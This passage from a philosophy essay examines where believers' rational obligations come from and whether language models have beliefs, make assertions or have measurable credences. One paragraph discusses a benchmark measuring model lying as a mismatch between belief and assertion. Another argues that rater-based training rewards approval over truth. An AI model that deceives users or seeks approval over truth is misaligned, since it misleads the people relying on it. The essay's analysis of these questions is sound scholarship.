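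Laurier's second objection, which concerns consequences, is more serious. On Brandom's account, anyone committed to the sky's being red is also committed to its not being blue. Laurier argues that having the first commitment without the second would be "plainly impossible", not irrational, since having the first already counts as having the second. This link between the commitments can't be an obligation, because people can fail to meet obligations. They can, however, refuse to acknowledge the second commitment, and that would be irrational. So the norm connects having one commitment with acknowledging another, which makes it a norm on performance.

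Laurier suggests a way to build this norm into the theory. Commitment to $p$ "rationally requires" acknowledging $q$ if nobody could be committed and fully entitled to $p$ without being fully entitled to $q$. A weaker relation, "rationally recommends", covers reasons that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone who knows that a match is dry has a reason to think it will light if struck, but if they also know that it is extremely cold, they have a reason to think it won't.

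MacFarlane has a similar difficulty with the idea of being obliged to a claim. He understands being obliged to pay taxes, but not being obliged to the claim that frogs are amphibians. A commitment to a claim can't be an obligation to assert everything that follows from it, because that task would be endless. Explaining it as an obligation to defend one's entitlement to the commitment is circular. MacFarlane concludes that commitments are more like strikes in baseball. A strike is part of the score and affects what the players must do, since a batter with three strikes has to leave, but it is not itself an obligation. Scorekeepers could write claims in red and yellow columns, never mention commitment or entitlement, and still be playing Brandom's game.

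A defender of Brandom can reply that the obligations fall on the scorekeepers. If Jill takes Tom to be committed to "red", she ought to take him to be committed to "coloured", and she may sanction him for commitments he is not entitled to. MacFarlane considers this reply incomplete because it relies on the idea of entitlement to a claim to explain what it is to treat someone as committed, and nobody has yet explained entitlement in terms of what people may do to one another.

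The gap matters for Brandom's theory of meaning, which is supposed to rest on these notions. It matters less for whether believers have obligations, because Laurier's norm on acknowledgement is enough for that. But the norm needs correcting because, as Gilbert Harman pointed out, people who notice a consequence of their beliefs may do better to give up one of the beliefs than to accept the consequence. If Ana sees readers walking into the library on Monday morning, she shouldn't conclude from the rule and the date that it is shut. The norm should therefore be wide-scope, forbidding a combination of attitudes without specifying which to drop. Ana may not keep her beliefs about the rule and the date while refusing to accept that the library is shut. In a later lecture, *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom takes up Harman's distinction between what implies what and how people should reason.

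### Brandom on artificial intelligence

Brandom discusses machines in a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He has no objection in principle to Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. In his view, anything that could really keep up its side of a conversation would be thinking. But he doubts that a program could produce this ability. He examines the claim that a program could produce the ability to talk by combining simple abilities that something unable to talk could have.

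His argument against this claim is about how people update their beliefs. Anyone who takes on a new commitment has to adjust the others, and which ones need adjusting depends on everything else the person is committed to, so almost any belief could turn out to be relevant. Language makes this much harder, because speakers can define as many properties as they like. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, which means that every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon whenever the refrigerator starts up. Sensible people ignore changes like this when they update their beliefs, but occasionally an equally strange property does matter.

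Speakers therefore need the ability to ignore most of what they could think about. An animal without language never needs this ability, because it can't think about fridgeons. Brandom infers that a program probably can't build the ability out of anything such an animal can do. In the library case, the notice changes a property of every chair in Ana's house, because each chair is now in a town whose library is open on Monday. Ana doesn't reconsider her chairs because of this, though she may well reconsider the overdue book lying on one of them.

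The inference is the weak point in Brandom's argument. No single step in long division is an ability to divide, but the steps together are enough. Brandom presents his conclusion only as plausible, and language models have made it less plausible. A computer runs a language model by doing a very large amount of arithmetic, each step of which a pocket calculator could do. Although nobody gave the model a list of things to ignore, a chatbot told about the notice will talk about opening hours and not mention the furniture.

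The same chapter treats training as a different way of getting complex abilities from simple ones, so a defender could say that the argument never applied to trained systems. This reply doesn't support the conclusion, because once training ends, the computer is running a program made of simple steps. If the model really does update its commitments, then a program of simple steps can do so.

### Whether language models make claims

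A language model can do more with the word "red" than the parrot can, since it can say what follows from "scarlet" and what "green" rules out. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* argues that having a concept consists in this sort of mastery, and that a system could in principle acquire it from text alone. Brandom uses "sapience" to mean conceptual understanding and "sentience" to mean the kind of awareness that animals have. If Simonelli is right, a machine could understand what it says without feeling anything.

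Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, also think that Brandom's theory suits these systems. Theories that explain meaning by a speaker's intentions first have to settle whether a model has any. Brandom starts from public norms, so Arai and Tsugawa can leave that question open. They find the norms in fine-tuning, where developers use people's rankings of answers to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. That network learns by reducing

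$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it falls to 0.13. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well.

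This procedure can teach a model to avoid contradicting itself, because the prompt may include earlier parts of the conversation and people can rate an answer lower if it conflicts with them. But a parrot's trainer also rewards some noises and not others, so reward alone can't be what separates a speaker from a parrot. Arai and Tsugawa's argument is stronger where it relies, as Simonelli's does, on what the trained model can do with the words.

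The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position in between, which Belshaw summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. Wolfendale accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, and compares their output to rumours. A rumour comes from many people, and perhaps none of them meant quite what it has come to mean. Others can still understand it, doubt it and trace where it came from. The comparison fits a single sentence of output better than a conversation, because people ask chatbots for their reasons and get answers, which they can't do with a rumour.

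Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, thinks those answers are only simulated. Sambrotta holds that language models behave in ways that happen to fit rules, but do not follow them. The models have learned which words tend to follow which, and statistical regularities of this kind cannot amount to norms. Children, by contrast, learn to talk among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them answerable for it. Sambrotta calls a model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitment.

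The point about statistics would also rule out commitments in people. A neuroscientist who described Ana's brain would find only regularities too, but Brandom doesn't conclude that Ana has no commitments, because in his theory the norms come from how people treat one another. Sambrotta needs to show that people don't, or shouldn't, treat chatbots as answerable, and how developers train chatbots doesn't settle this.

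Brandom's theory gives little support to another common complaint, that a chatbot invents its explanations afterwards, so they were never its reasons. MacFarlane points out that Tom can defend "that apple is ripe" by saying that it is a red Winesap, even if he didn't arrive at his judgement that way. The score depends on how a speaker responds when someone challenges the reason, not on how the speaker came to make the claim.

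Muhammad tested this on a small scale. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model argued for regulation instead of a ban, partly because these companions offer "genuine comfort" to lonely people. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called these serious concerns, compared the companions to social media and dating apps, and kept its conclusion. Finally, Muhammad asked it to assume that long-term studies had found that the companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread.

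Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone ought to revise a view but didn't clearly revise its own. It never said that its claim about comfort was false. He concedes that people often fail this standard too, and that three prompts are a narrow test.

The test also has a flaw he doesn't mention. He stipulated the studies, and a conditional answer is the right response to a stipulation. If Cora asks Ana to suppose a notice says the library is open, Ana should say what she would conclude if there were one, not announce that the rule is false. A fairer test would give the model a real study and check whether it keeps relying on the claim about comfort. The second prompt shows even less, because a person can accept all the harsher descriptions and still reasonably prefer regulation to a ban.

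Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues against assertion by machines without relying on Brandom. On this account, when a speaker gives a listener knowledge by telling them something, the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. This respect demands respect in return, because someone who benefits from it without returning it is free riding. People owe chatbots no such respect, so chatbots can't have it for people. Assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively, and cooperative speech requires discursive respect, so present models can't assert anything.

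Some philosophers think machines plainly make assertions. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, if passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari replies that either the computer's announcement depends on respect, in which case the computer can't make it, or it passes on knowledge in some other way.

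Almotahari's argument rests on the premise that people owe chatbots nothing in return. Any grounds for suspecting that a chatbot cares about getting things right would also be grounds for doubting that premise. The argument also leaves open Brandom's question of whether others can hold a speaker to what it says. A customer can hold a swindler to what he said even though the swindler had no respect for the customer when he lied.

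### What being answerable requires

Treating something as answerable is not enough to give it commitments. A printer has none, even if people shout at it. Brandom says that commitments come from people's attitudes, but scorekeepers can get the score wrong. Similarly, the tavern trick worked only on men who could serve as soldiers. Someone who treats the parrot as a speaker soon has to stop, because the parrot has no reply to "So it isn't green, then?" A chatbot does have a reply, usually a relevant one, so people can go on treating it as answerable for as long as they like. This ability to reply is most of what Brandom's account requires.

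Whether an artificial agent can be sanctioned is a harder question. For Brandom, a sanction need not be painful. The boy who cried wolf is sanctioned when the villagers stop believing him, because he can no longer tell people things. A chatbot can lose this power too, when its users stop relying on it. But the boy cares about the loss because he wants help when the wolf comes, while a chatbot that only answers questions may have nothing at stake. An artificial agent that has to persuade people to lend it a book or approve a purchase does worse at its task once they stop believing it. Such an agent can be sanctioned if a sanction only has to affect what the speaker can achieve. If the speaker has to care about the loss, the answer depends on whether machines care about anything.

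In practice, the sanctions often fall on someone other than the artificial agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's defence, which it read as suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Sambrotta denies that chatbots speak on behalf of others, on the grounds that ordinary conversations with them have no identifiable person or organisation behind the words. In this case, however, the airline was behind them. A company can be answerable for a chatbot's statements without the chatbot being answerable for anything, just as a newspaper, rather than its printing press, is answerable for a misprint.

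Memory matters less than it first appears. A man who forgets what he said last week is still committed to it, on Brandom's view as on Levi's, because other people are keeping the score. He needs access to what he said only in order to defend it or take it back, and a written record will do. Within one conversation a chatbot has such a record, since the earlier messages are part of its prompt. (Whether the same speaker is still there in the next conversation is a separate problem.)

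Having the record doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will use it. Suppose a chatbot has told a user that the library closes on every public holiday and that Monday is one, and the user mentions a notice saying the library will be open on Monday. The chatbot apologises and says that the library is open on Monday after all. Ten messages later it warns the user about the next public holiday, because the library closes on all of them. This is consistent if the chatbot has concluded that Monday isn't a public holiday, which the user can check by asking. If the chatbot answers that Monday is a public holiday, it is still committed to the rule, the date and the notice, which can't all be true, so its apology didn't resolve the contradiction.

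## The view that the obligations come from belief's aim at truth

On a further account, introduced by Hofweber and colleagues, believers' obligations come from the nature of belief, because a belief is defective if it is false. Levi traces the obligations instead to the believer's own undertaking, and Brandom to the people who keep score. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a person who can't cook but imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. She makes no mistake by imagining this, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, however much it helps her confidence in the kitchen. Similarly, anyone who believes the library's rule, the date and the notice must be wrong about at least one of them, while someone who only imagines all three does nothing wrong.

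### What "aiming at truth" means

The slogan that beliefs aim at truth comes from Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self* (1973). He lists it first among five features of belief and means three modest things by it: people can assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and saying "I believe that it is raining" normally conveys that it is raining. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, objects that the first two also hold for imagining. Later philosophers use the slogan for a stronger claim, that a belief is correct only if it is true.

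Philosophers disagree about where this standard comes from, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains. David Velleman took the aim almost literally. On his view, people sometimes try to get an answer right, and at other times mechanisms such as perception keep their beliefs in line with the facts without any intention on their part. Nishi Shah objected that this can't explain how people deliberate. Someone who wonders whether to believe that the library will be open has to ask whether it will be open, and a large reward for believing it doesn't help answer that question. But wishful thinking influences people when they aren't deliberating, so the mechanisms can't be strict enough to exclude everything except evidence.

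Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, settled on a joint view with two parts. Evidence and reasoning regulate beliefs for truth, at least to some extent, and the concept of belief also includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. People who ask themselves whether to believe something are already applying that standard. Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, treats correctness as a value instead. A false belief is bad in its own way, and worse the more confident the believer is. He derives the requirements of rationality from this value, without arguing that anyone intends beliefs to be true or that evolution gave them that function. (Some philosophers reject the whole approach, among them Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*.)

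The aim at truth also seems to make belief involuntary. Williams argues that nobody can believe something at will, because someone who knew they had acquired an opinion regardless of its truth could not still regard it as a belief. If people can't choose their beliefs, and "ought" implies "can", they may have no obligations about them. But Shah and Velleman point out that people can deliberate about what to believe by considering what is true. An obligation to respond to a contradiction requires only that ability, not the ability to believe at will.

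### From truth to consistency and closure

The account needs an argument to get from truth, which is a standard for single beliefs, to consistency and closure, which concern how beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) presents one that scores beliefs. A true belief gains $R$ points, a false belief loses $W$, and suspending judgement scores zero. If someone believes two propositions that can't both be true, their best possible score is $R-W$. If error is worse than truth is good, so that $W>R$, even that score is below zero, and suspending judgement on both would have been better whatever the facts are.

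The condition that $W>R$ is essential. David Owens points out that a guess aims at truth too, since a false guess is a failed guess. But wrong guesses often carry no penalty, and someone with two entries in a competition may sensibly submit incompatible answers. With $R=2$ and $W=1$, believing both a proposition and its negation scores 1 whatever the facts are, which is better than suspending judgement. The aim at truth therefore rules out contradictions only for those who care more about avoiding error than about being right.

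For larger inconsistent sets, the argument needs $W$ to be even higher relative to $R$. Since any two of the rule, the date and the notice can be true together, someone who believes all three may score as much as $2R-W$. Suspending judgement on all three is sure to score higher only if $W>2R$. With $R=1$ and $W=1.5$, believing all three scores 0.5 if only one is false, and no other combination of belief and suspended judgement is certain to score higher. In a lottery with $n$ tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose is wrong only once, so the condition becomes $W>(n-1)R$. No fixed values of $R$ and $W$ satisfy this for every lottery, so the argument can't show that belief sets of every size must be consistent.

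In *Veritism and the Normativity of Logic*, Shoaibi reaches a similar conclusion by considering a scientist who has written a long, careful book. The scientist believes every claim in it, but she also believes that it contains a mistake, because long books usually do. One of her beliefs must be false, but she doesn't seem irrational.

The argument for closure is weaker. Williams remarks that every belief ought ideally to be true, but that not every truth ought ideally to be believed. A person who has never put the rule and the date together has no false belief about Monday, and so does not violate the truth standard. The standard better supports the wide-scope norm that Shoaibi discusses, which forbids believing the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion.

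A cautious believer may even have reason to suspend judgement about a conclusion that follows from her beliefs. On the same scoring, believing a proposition has a better expected score than suspending judgement only if one's credence in it is above $W/(R+W)$. If $W=2R$, the threshold is two thirds. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.8 in the rule and 0.8 in the date, that the two are independent, and that nothing else would close the library on Monday. Her credence that it will be shut is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which is below the threshold, so her expected score is best if she believes the rule and the date but suspends judgement about Monday. Levi's believer does not face this problem, because everything in $K$ already has a credence of 1.

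### Williams's machine

Williams tests his account of belief on an imaginary machine. It gathers information through sensors, moves from some of its states to others by something like inference, and prints out messages. It distinguishes between propositions it puts forward as true and those it only tries out in an argument. The machine therefore has, more or less, three of the five features Williams attributes to belief. Its states can be true or false, it expresses them in something like assertions, and some of them rest on others as evidence.

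For Williams, the important feature the machine lacks is the possibility of insincerity. People can say things they don't believe, and they can keep their beliefs to themselves. The machine's inner state directly produces its print-out, so a mismatch between the two is a malfunction rather than an attempt to mislead. Williams concludes that the machine has only "B states", which fall short of beliefs, because full belief requires the ability to decide whether to say what one believes.

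Williams nevertheless allows that the machine knows things, such as when an aircraft leaves. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. Williams thinks they hold this view because they focus on the position of an examiner, who already has the answer and wants to check whether a candidate really knows it. More often, people are looking for someone who can tell them what they don't know. In his example, a woman who is having an affair tells her lover, "He knows." It would be absurd for the lover to object that her husband only heard it from the gossip next door and so doesn't really know. Her husband has found out through a chain of information that starts near the facts, and the machine can find things out in this way too.

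The claim about knowledge is more convincing than the claim about belief. A man born unable to lie or keep his thoughts to himself would plainly still have beliefs. If he thought the library was shut, he would say so, stay at home and be surprised to see people coming back with books. Unlike the machine, he has things he wants to do. The last of Williams's five features is that beliefs explain actions in combination with a person's "projects", and Williams gives the machine no projects. Their absence is a better reason to doubt that the machine has beliefs, but this reason would not apply to an artificial agent that pursues goals.

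If the obligations come from belief's aim at truth, insincerity also has no bearing on them. Williams accepts that the machine's states meet his condition about truth. If the machine had B states for the rule, the date and the notice, at least one would be false, just as for a person. Being able to deceive people would not make this better or worse.

Some language models may pass the test in any case. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying by establishing what a model believes separately from what it asserts. It finds that larger models answer the questions about belief more consistently, and it treats this as evidence that models have beliefs their assertions can contradict. But a mismatch between two outputs does not by itself show a decision to deceive, since an actor also says things on stage that he would deny offstage, without meaning to deceive anyone.

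### Predicting text and getting things right

Hofweber and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that states inside a language model represent the world, and ask what would make such a state correct. Pre-training adjusts the network to predict the next token, so a state inside it works as it should if it improves the predictions. Many texts repeat the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A pre-trained model that continues those texts with the same myth has predicted well, and its internal states are not defective just because the myth is false. The same would apply to a complete model of the world inside the network. If a simpler but false picture made the text easier to predict, the network would predict better with that picture than with the true one. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of these states, so none of them is a belief.

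They also argue that the text a model learns from is full of contradictions. A model that learned it properly would presumably be incoherent, so demanding coherence would conflict with its task. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even if their evidence about it conflicts.

This second argument is less persuasive. A historian can describe contradictory chronicles without contradicting herself, because she is only reporting their contents. Similarly, a network could coherently represent that the library is open on Monday in 70% of texts and shut in 30%. The case that pre-trained models are arational has to rest on what their internal states are for.

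On their view, developers can change this in three ways. They can fine-tune a model on the judgements of people who reward truthful answers. They can connect it to a camera or another source of perception whose function is to register how things are. Or they can train it from the start on text chosen for being true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because then truth wouldn't be part of the training's purpose. Once truth is the standard for a model's states, those states can be beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs can't all meet that standard, so the consistency norm applies.

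This last step depends on how the training penalises mistakes. If it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", then $W$ is zero and the model does best by guessing. Such training rewards true answers without discouraging contradictory ones. Training supports even the ban on believing two incompatible propositions only if it penalises a false answer more than it rewards a true one. Fine-tuning for truthfulness, as Hofweber and colleagues describe it, may or may not do this.

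Even if the norm applies, it is hard to tell when a fine-tuned model has broken it. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to be truthful, or it may be doing what it was first trained to do, which was to learn text that contains contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by training a model from scratch on text whose coherence the experimenters control. Hase and colleagues have since done this.

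### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Norms on credence apply only to something that has credences. A language model gives probabilities to tokens, and these are not degrees of belief in propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other by asking the model, "Is it the case that $p$?" The simplest measure would be the probability that the next token is "yes". This comes out too low, because a model may also agree by saying "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement:

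$$as(p)=\sum_{s\in AS}P(s\mid q_p)$$

Here $q_p$ is the question put to the model, and $AS$ is the set of assenting replies. The dissent probability $ds(p)$ is the same sum over $DS$, the set of replies such as "no" and "never". A model may also avoid the question, for instance by replying that it can't discuss such matters. The measure ignores these replies by taking assent as a share of assent and dissent together:

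$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether the library is open on Monday. It gives a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.15 to other forms of agreement, 0.18 to "no", 0.02 to other forms of disagreement and 0.20 to everything else. Then $as(p)=0.60$ and $ds(p)=0.20$, so the model's credence is $0.60/0.80$, or 0.75. A simpler approximation that uses only "yes" and "no" gives $0.45/0.63$, or about 0.71.

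Replies such as "I am quite sure that $p$", which describe the model's own confidence, don't count as assent. Leaving them out makes it possible to check whether a model that claims to be certain has a high credence.

The formula measures how readily a model agrees, which is only part of what strength of belief usually means. Hofweber and colleagues say that a strong belief is harder to give up in the face of new evidence, and a single question can't test that. A model that tends to agree with whatever anyone asks will also get undeservedly high scores. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula fails for a model that can lie. Williams holds that belief requires the ability to lie, so the formula would be unreliable for any model that met his requirement.

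Another way to measure credence is to infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and find that it works well for highly capable models, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. This method is closer to what people do when they judge how strongly a friend believes something, since they look at more than one answer. But a thermostat's behaviour can also be predicted from one number, so the method's success shows only that talk of belief is useful for prediction.

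### Why credences should add up

The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 by design, but the two credences come from separate questions. A model with a slight tendency to agree might have a credence of 0.6 that the library is open on Monday and 0.6 that it isn't.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument, which Hofweber and colleagues adopt, that anyone who aims at truth should avoid such credences. It needs a measure of how far credences are from the facts. The usual choice is the Brier score, which takes the difference between each credence and the truth value of the proposition (1 if true, 0 if false), squares it and adds up the results:

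$$BR(cr)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(tv(p_i)-cr(p_i)\big)^2$$

A lower score is better. If the library is open, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score $(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.16+0.36=0.52$. If it is shut, the two terms change places and the score is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score $0.25+0.25=0.50$ in either case, so they are closer to the truth whether the library is open or shut. One can work this out without knowing anything about the library.

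A diagram with credence in $p$ on one axis and credence in not-$p$ on the other shows why this happens. The two possible states of the world are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from a person's credences to the point for the actual world. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), reduces the squared distance to each end by 0.02. Moving from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.25) reduces each by 0.045. Joyce proved that the same holds for larger sets of propositions. For any credences that break the laws of probability, some alternative obeys those laws and is more accurate in every possible world, but no alternative is more accurate in every world than credences that already obey them.

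The result depends on the measure. If the score added up the differences without squaring them, 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, and the argument would fail. But there is a good reason to reject that measure, which is that someone with a credence of 0.75 would expect a better score from pretending to be certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most such arguments now assume "strictly proper" measures, under which people whose credences obey the laws of probability expect their own credences to score best.

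The argument counts against credences of 0.6 and 0.6, but it doesn't show that 0.5 and 0.5 should replace them. If the notice is on the library's door, the believer's credences should probably be 0.95 and 0.05. Norms about evidence need a further argument, and Meacham doubts that accuracy alone can justify them. A language model's incoherence may come from how it answers rather than from its beliefs. If it agrees too readily, that tendency is part of the cause, and the remedy is to make it less agreeable.

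### Evidence, editing and today's agents

Consistency and the laws of probability govern beliefs at one time. The usual norm on how credences should change is the Bayesian one, that on learning $E$ a believer's new credence in $p$ should equal their old credence in $p$ given $E$:

$$cr_{\text{new}}(p)=cr_{\text{old}}(p\mid E)=\frac{cr_{\text{old}}(p\land E)}{cr_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

In 2024 Hofweber and colleagues argued that this norm didn't yet apply to language models. Developers change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or editing its weights, and these changes aren't responses to reasons. It was also unclear what could count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world.

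Hofweber and colleagues are right about editing. They say that editing a model isn't a rational change, but that the coherence norms apply to the model afterwards. If an engineer edits a model so that it holds that the library is open on Monday, it may still hold the rule and the date, which together imply that the library is closed. Williams describes a similar case, in which a father whose son has almost certainly drowned considers asking a hypnotist to make him believe that the boy is alive. The hypnotist would give him the belief without a reason for it. His other beliefs would still imply that his son was dead, and he would have to get rid of them one after another.

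The claim about evidence doesn't fit today's agents, which search the web, open files, run programs and act on the results. Hofweber and colleagues count what people learn from others through communication as evidence, and a notice on a library's website is communication. A chatbot without tools could read the same notice if a user pasted it into the conversation.

According to Williams, a person's belief rests on evidence when they have it because of the evidence and, other things being equal, would lose it if they stopped believing the evidence. Experimenters can use this as a test by running an agent once with the notice among its search results and once without. If it plans a Monday visit only when it has seen the notice, its expectation that the library will be open depends on the notice. This dependence needn't be rational, since people also believe things because of irrelevant associations,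 but the updating norm can be used to assess it.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared how models respond to different kinds of evidence. The models were accurate and confident when the evidence matched the question, and had low confidence when it was irrelevant. On the Bayesian norm, irrelevant evidence should not change a credence, so a model that became less sure of the library's hours after reading about the price of fish would be updating badly. Smolin and Wilder also offer ways to study how a model's beliefs develop as it reasons.

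An agent's response to a notice usually affects only the current task and any notes it saves, not its weights, which limits how long the change lasts. But if coherence norms bind an agent while it plans a trip to the library, the norm on updating presumably binds it during that task too.

### Whether training can create an obligation

People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, and some of their beliefs are false. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection and leave it open, noting that philosophers have similar worries about whether perception connects people to the world or only to how it appears. But the cases differ, because raters have opinions and eyes don't. Two raters may disagree, for example, about whether the library closes on every public holiday. If fine-tuning really rewards agreement with the raters, its standard is their opinion, and truth is no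 more the standard for a fine-tuned model's states than for a pre-trained model's. Developers can avoid the problem where a program can check the answers, as with sums or with code that has to pass tests, but few questions about libraries can be checked this way.

One way to settle what a state is for is to look at its history. Ruth Millikan gave an influential account of biological function along these lines in 1984, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers count it among the theories on which beliefs have truth as a functional goal. On her account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners survive and pass on hearts of the same kind. A heart that can't pump is defective, although nobody designed it. Training resembles this process in that changes to the weights persist because they improved the model's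 score.

The comparison helps less than it seems to. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Philosophers have long disputed whether the state that triggers the snap represents flies or small dark things, since the frog's ancestors met both together. Millikan answers that it represents food, because food kept those ancestors alive. When a model is trained with human raters, true answers and answers the raters believe also usually coincide, but the model is rewarded for the raters' approval, whether or not the answer is true. By Millikan's reasoning, the model's states have the function of winning approval.

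Hofweber and colleagues could argue instead that the developers were aiming at truth, but having truth as a standard isn't enough for belief. The publishers of an encyclopedia also intend it to be true. A false entry is defective because it is false, and two contradictory entries can't both be correct. Yet nobody concludes that the encyclopedia has beliefs or ought to change its mind.

It isn't enough for an obligation either. Shah and Velleman hold that how an attitude ought to turn out doesn't necessarily depend on how it is regulated. Shoaibi makes a related point about toasters. People can infer from a toaster's function that it ought to toast bread, and judge toasters by that standard. But a toaster can't use that standard to do anything, and it would be absurd to give it advice.

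Shoaibi contrasts this with the case of Yaya, who is looking for a key. A trusted friend has told her that it is in one of two drawers, and she has found the first one empty. Someone who asks, "Didn't you just look in the first drawer?" gives her no new information but helps her see where the key must be. A user can try the same with a chatbot that still recommends a visit on Monday despite having the rule and the date in its conversation, by asking what the library does on public holidays without mentioning Monday. If the chatbot withdraws its recommendation because it has now put the rule and the date together, logic has guided it much as it guided Yaya.

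## The view that a state which cannot be revised is not a belief

A hint like that only helps a system that is able to take it. The philosopher Grace Helton makes a similar ability a condition of having beliefs at all. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that if a person is unable to give up some view in the face of good evidence against it, the view is not a belief, though it may be an assumption or a pretence. The argument has two premises:

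1. Anyone who believes something, and has strong and undefeated evidence against it, has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already possess.

Together these imply that anyone who believes something and has such evidence against it is able to revise the belief. Evidence is undefeated if nothing else the person knows undermines it. The notice about Monday would be strong evidence, but a reader who sees last year's date on it has reason to disregard it. Revising a belief can mean dropping it, suspending judgement or just becoming less confident.

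People usually cite the principle that "ought" implies "can" to excuse people from duties. For example, nobody has a duty to leap a mile-wide chasm to save a child, because nobody can. Helton instead assumes that believers have an obligation to revise their beliefs, and uses the principle to draw a conclusion about what beliefs are. Levi, Brandom, and Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, all try to explain where believers' obligations come from.

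### The obligation and the ability

Helton supports the first premise mostly with examples. Someone who believes there is fruit on the kitchen table and then sees an empty bowl ought to change their mind. Other obligations can outweigh this one. A parent who has seen footage of her daughter shoplifting may have a moral duty to believe the girl's denial, but she is still rationally obliged to revise.

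Shah and Velleman answered the worry that people can't choose their beliefs by pointing out that people can deliberate about them. Helton instead denies that obligations cover only what people do voluntarily. A woman whose friend has hurt her can reasonably blame the friend for feeling no remorse, and would have more reason to be upset if she found out that the friend had faked remorse. Yet most people couldn't feel gratitude towards someone they loathe, even for a large reward. People can also do many things without doing them at will, such as fall asleep or recognise a relative's voice. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* attributes a related view to Boyle and Hieronymi, who treat believing as an activity that people have to answer for even though it is neither intentional nor voluntary.

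This defence makes the first premise harder to extend to machines. Helton holds that people are to blame for a belief when it reflects how much they care about truth. On that view, a chatbot that ignores the notice is at fault only if it cares about truth, which is much harder to establish than that it can change its answers. Helton allows that people might instead have obligations about their beliefs because beliefs respond to reasons, a condition a chatbot might meet without caring about anything.

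The second premise requires only ability, and people are often able to do things they have little inclination to do. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment on opinions about neuro-enhancement, the use of medicines to improve mental, artistic or athletic abilities. Participants chose one of eight arguments to read, four on each side. They tended to pick one they already agreed with, and their views hardly moved. People moderated their views when the experimenters encouraged them to read an argument from the other side. Helton compares a belief that resists evidence in this way to a fragile glass in thick padding, which is still breakable even though the padding keeps it from breaking.

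Abilities that a person could acquire don't count. People who can't read Mandarin have no obligation to change their minds because of a Mandarin text, even if they could take lessons. One might say that they lack the evidence, but Helton also imagines a woman in the middle of a long proof who has all the evidence she needs and is at the limit of what her mind can process. Helton thinks she has no obligation to draw the conclusion. Levi would say that she is already committed to it and should look for a way to improve, perhaps with pencil and paper. The same principle counts against a norm to believe every truth, as Wei (2019) notes, because nobody can believe them all.

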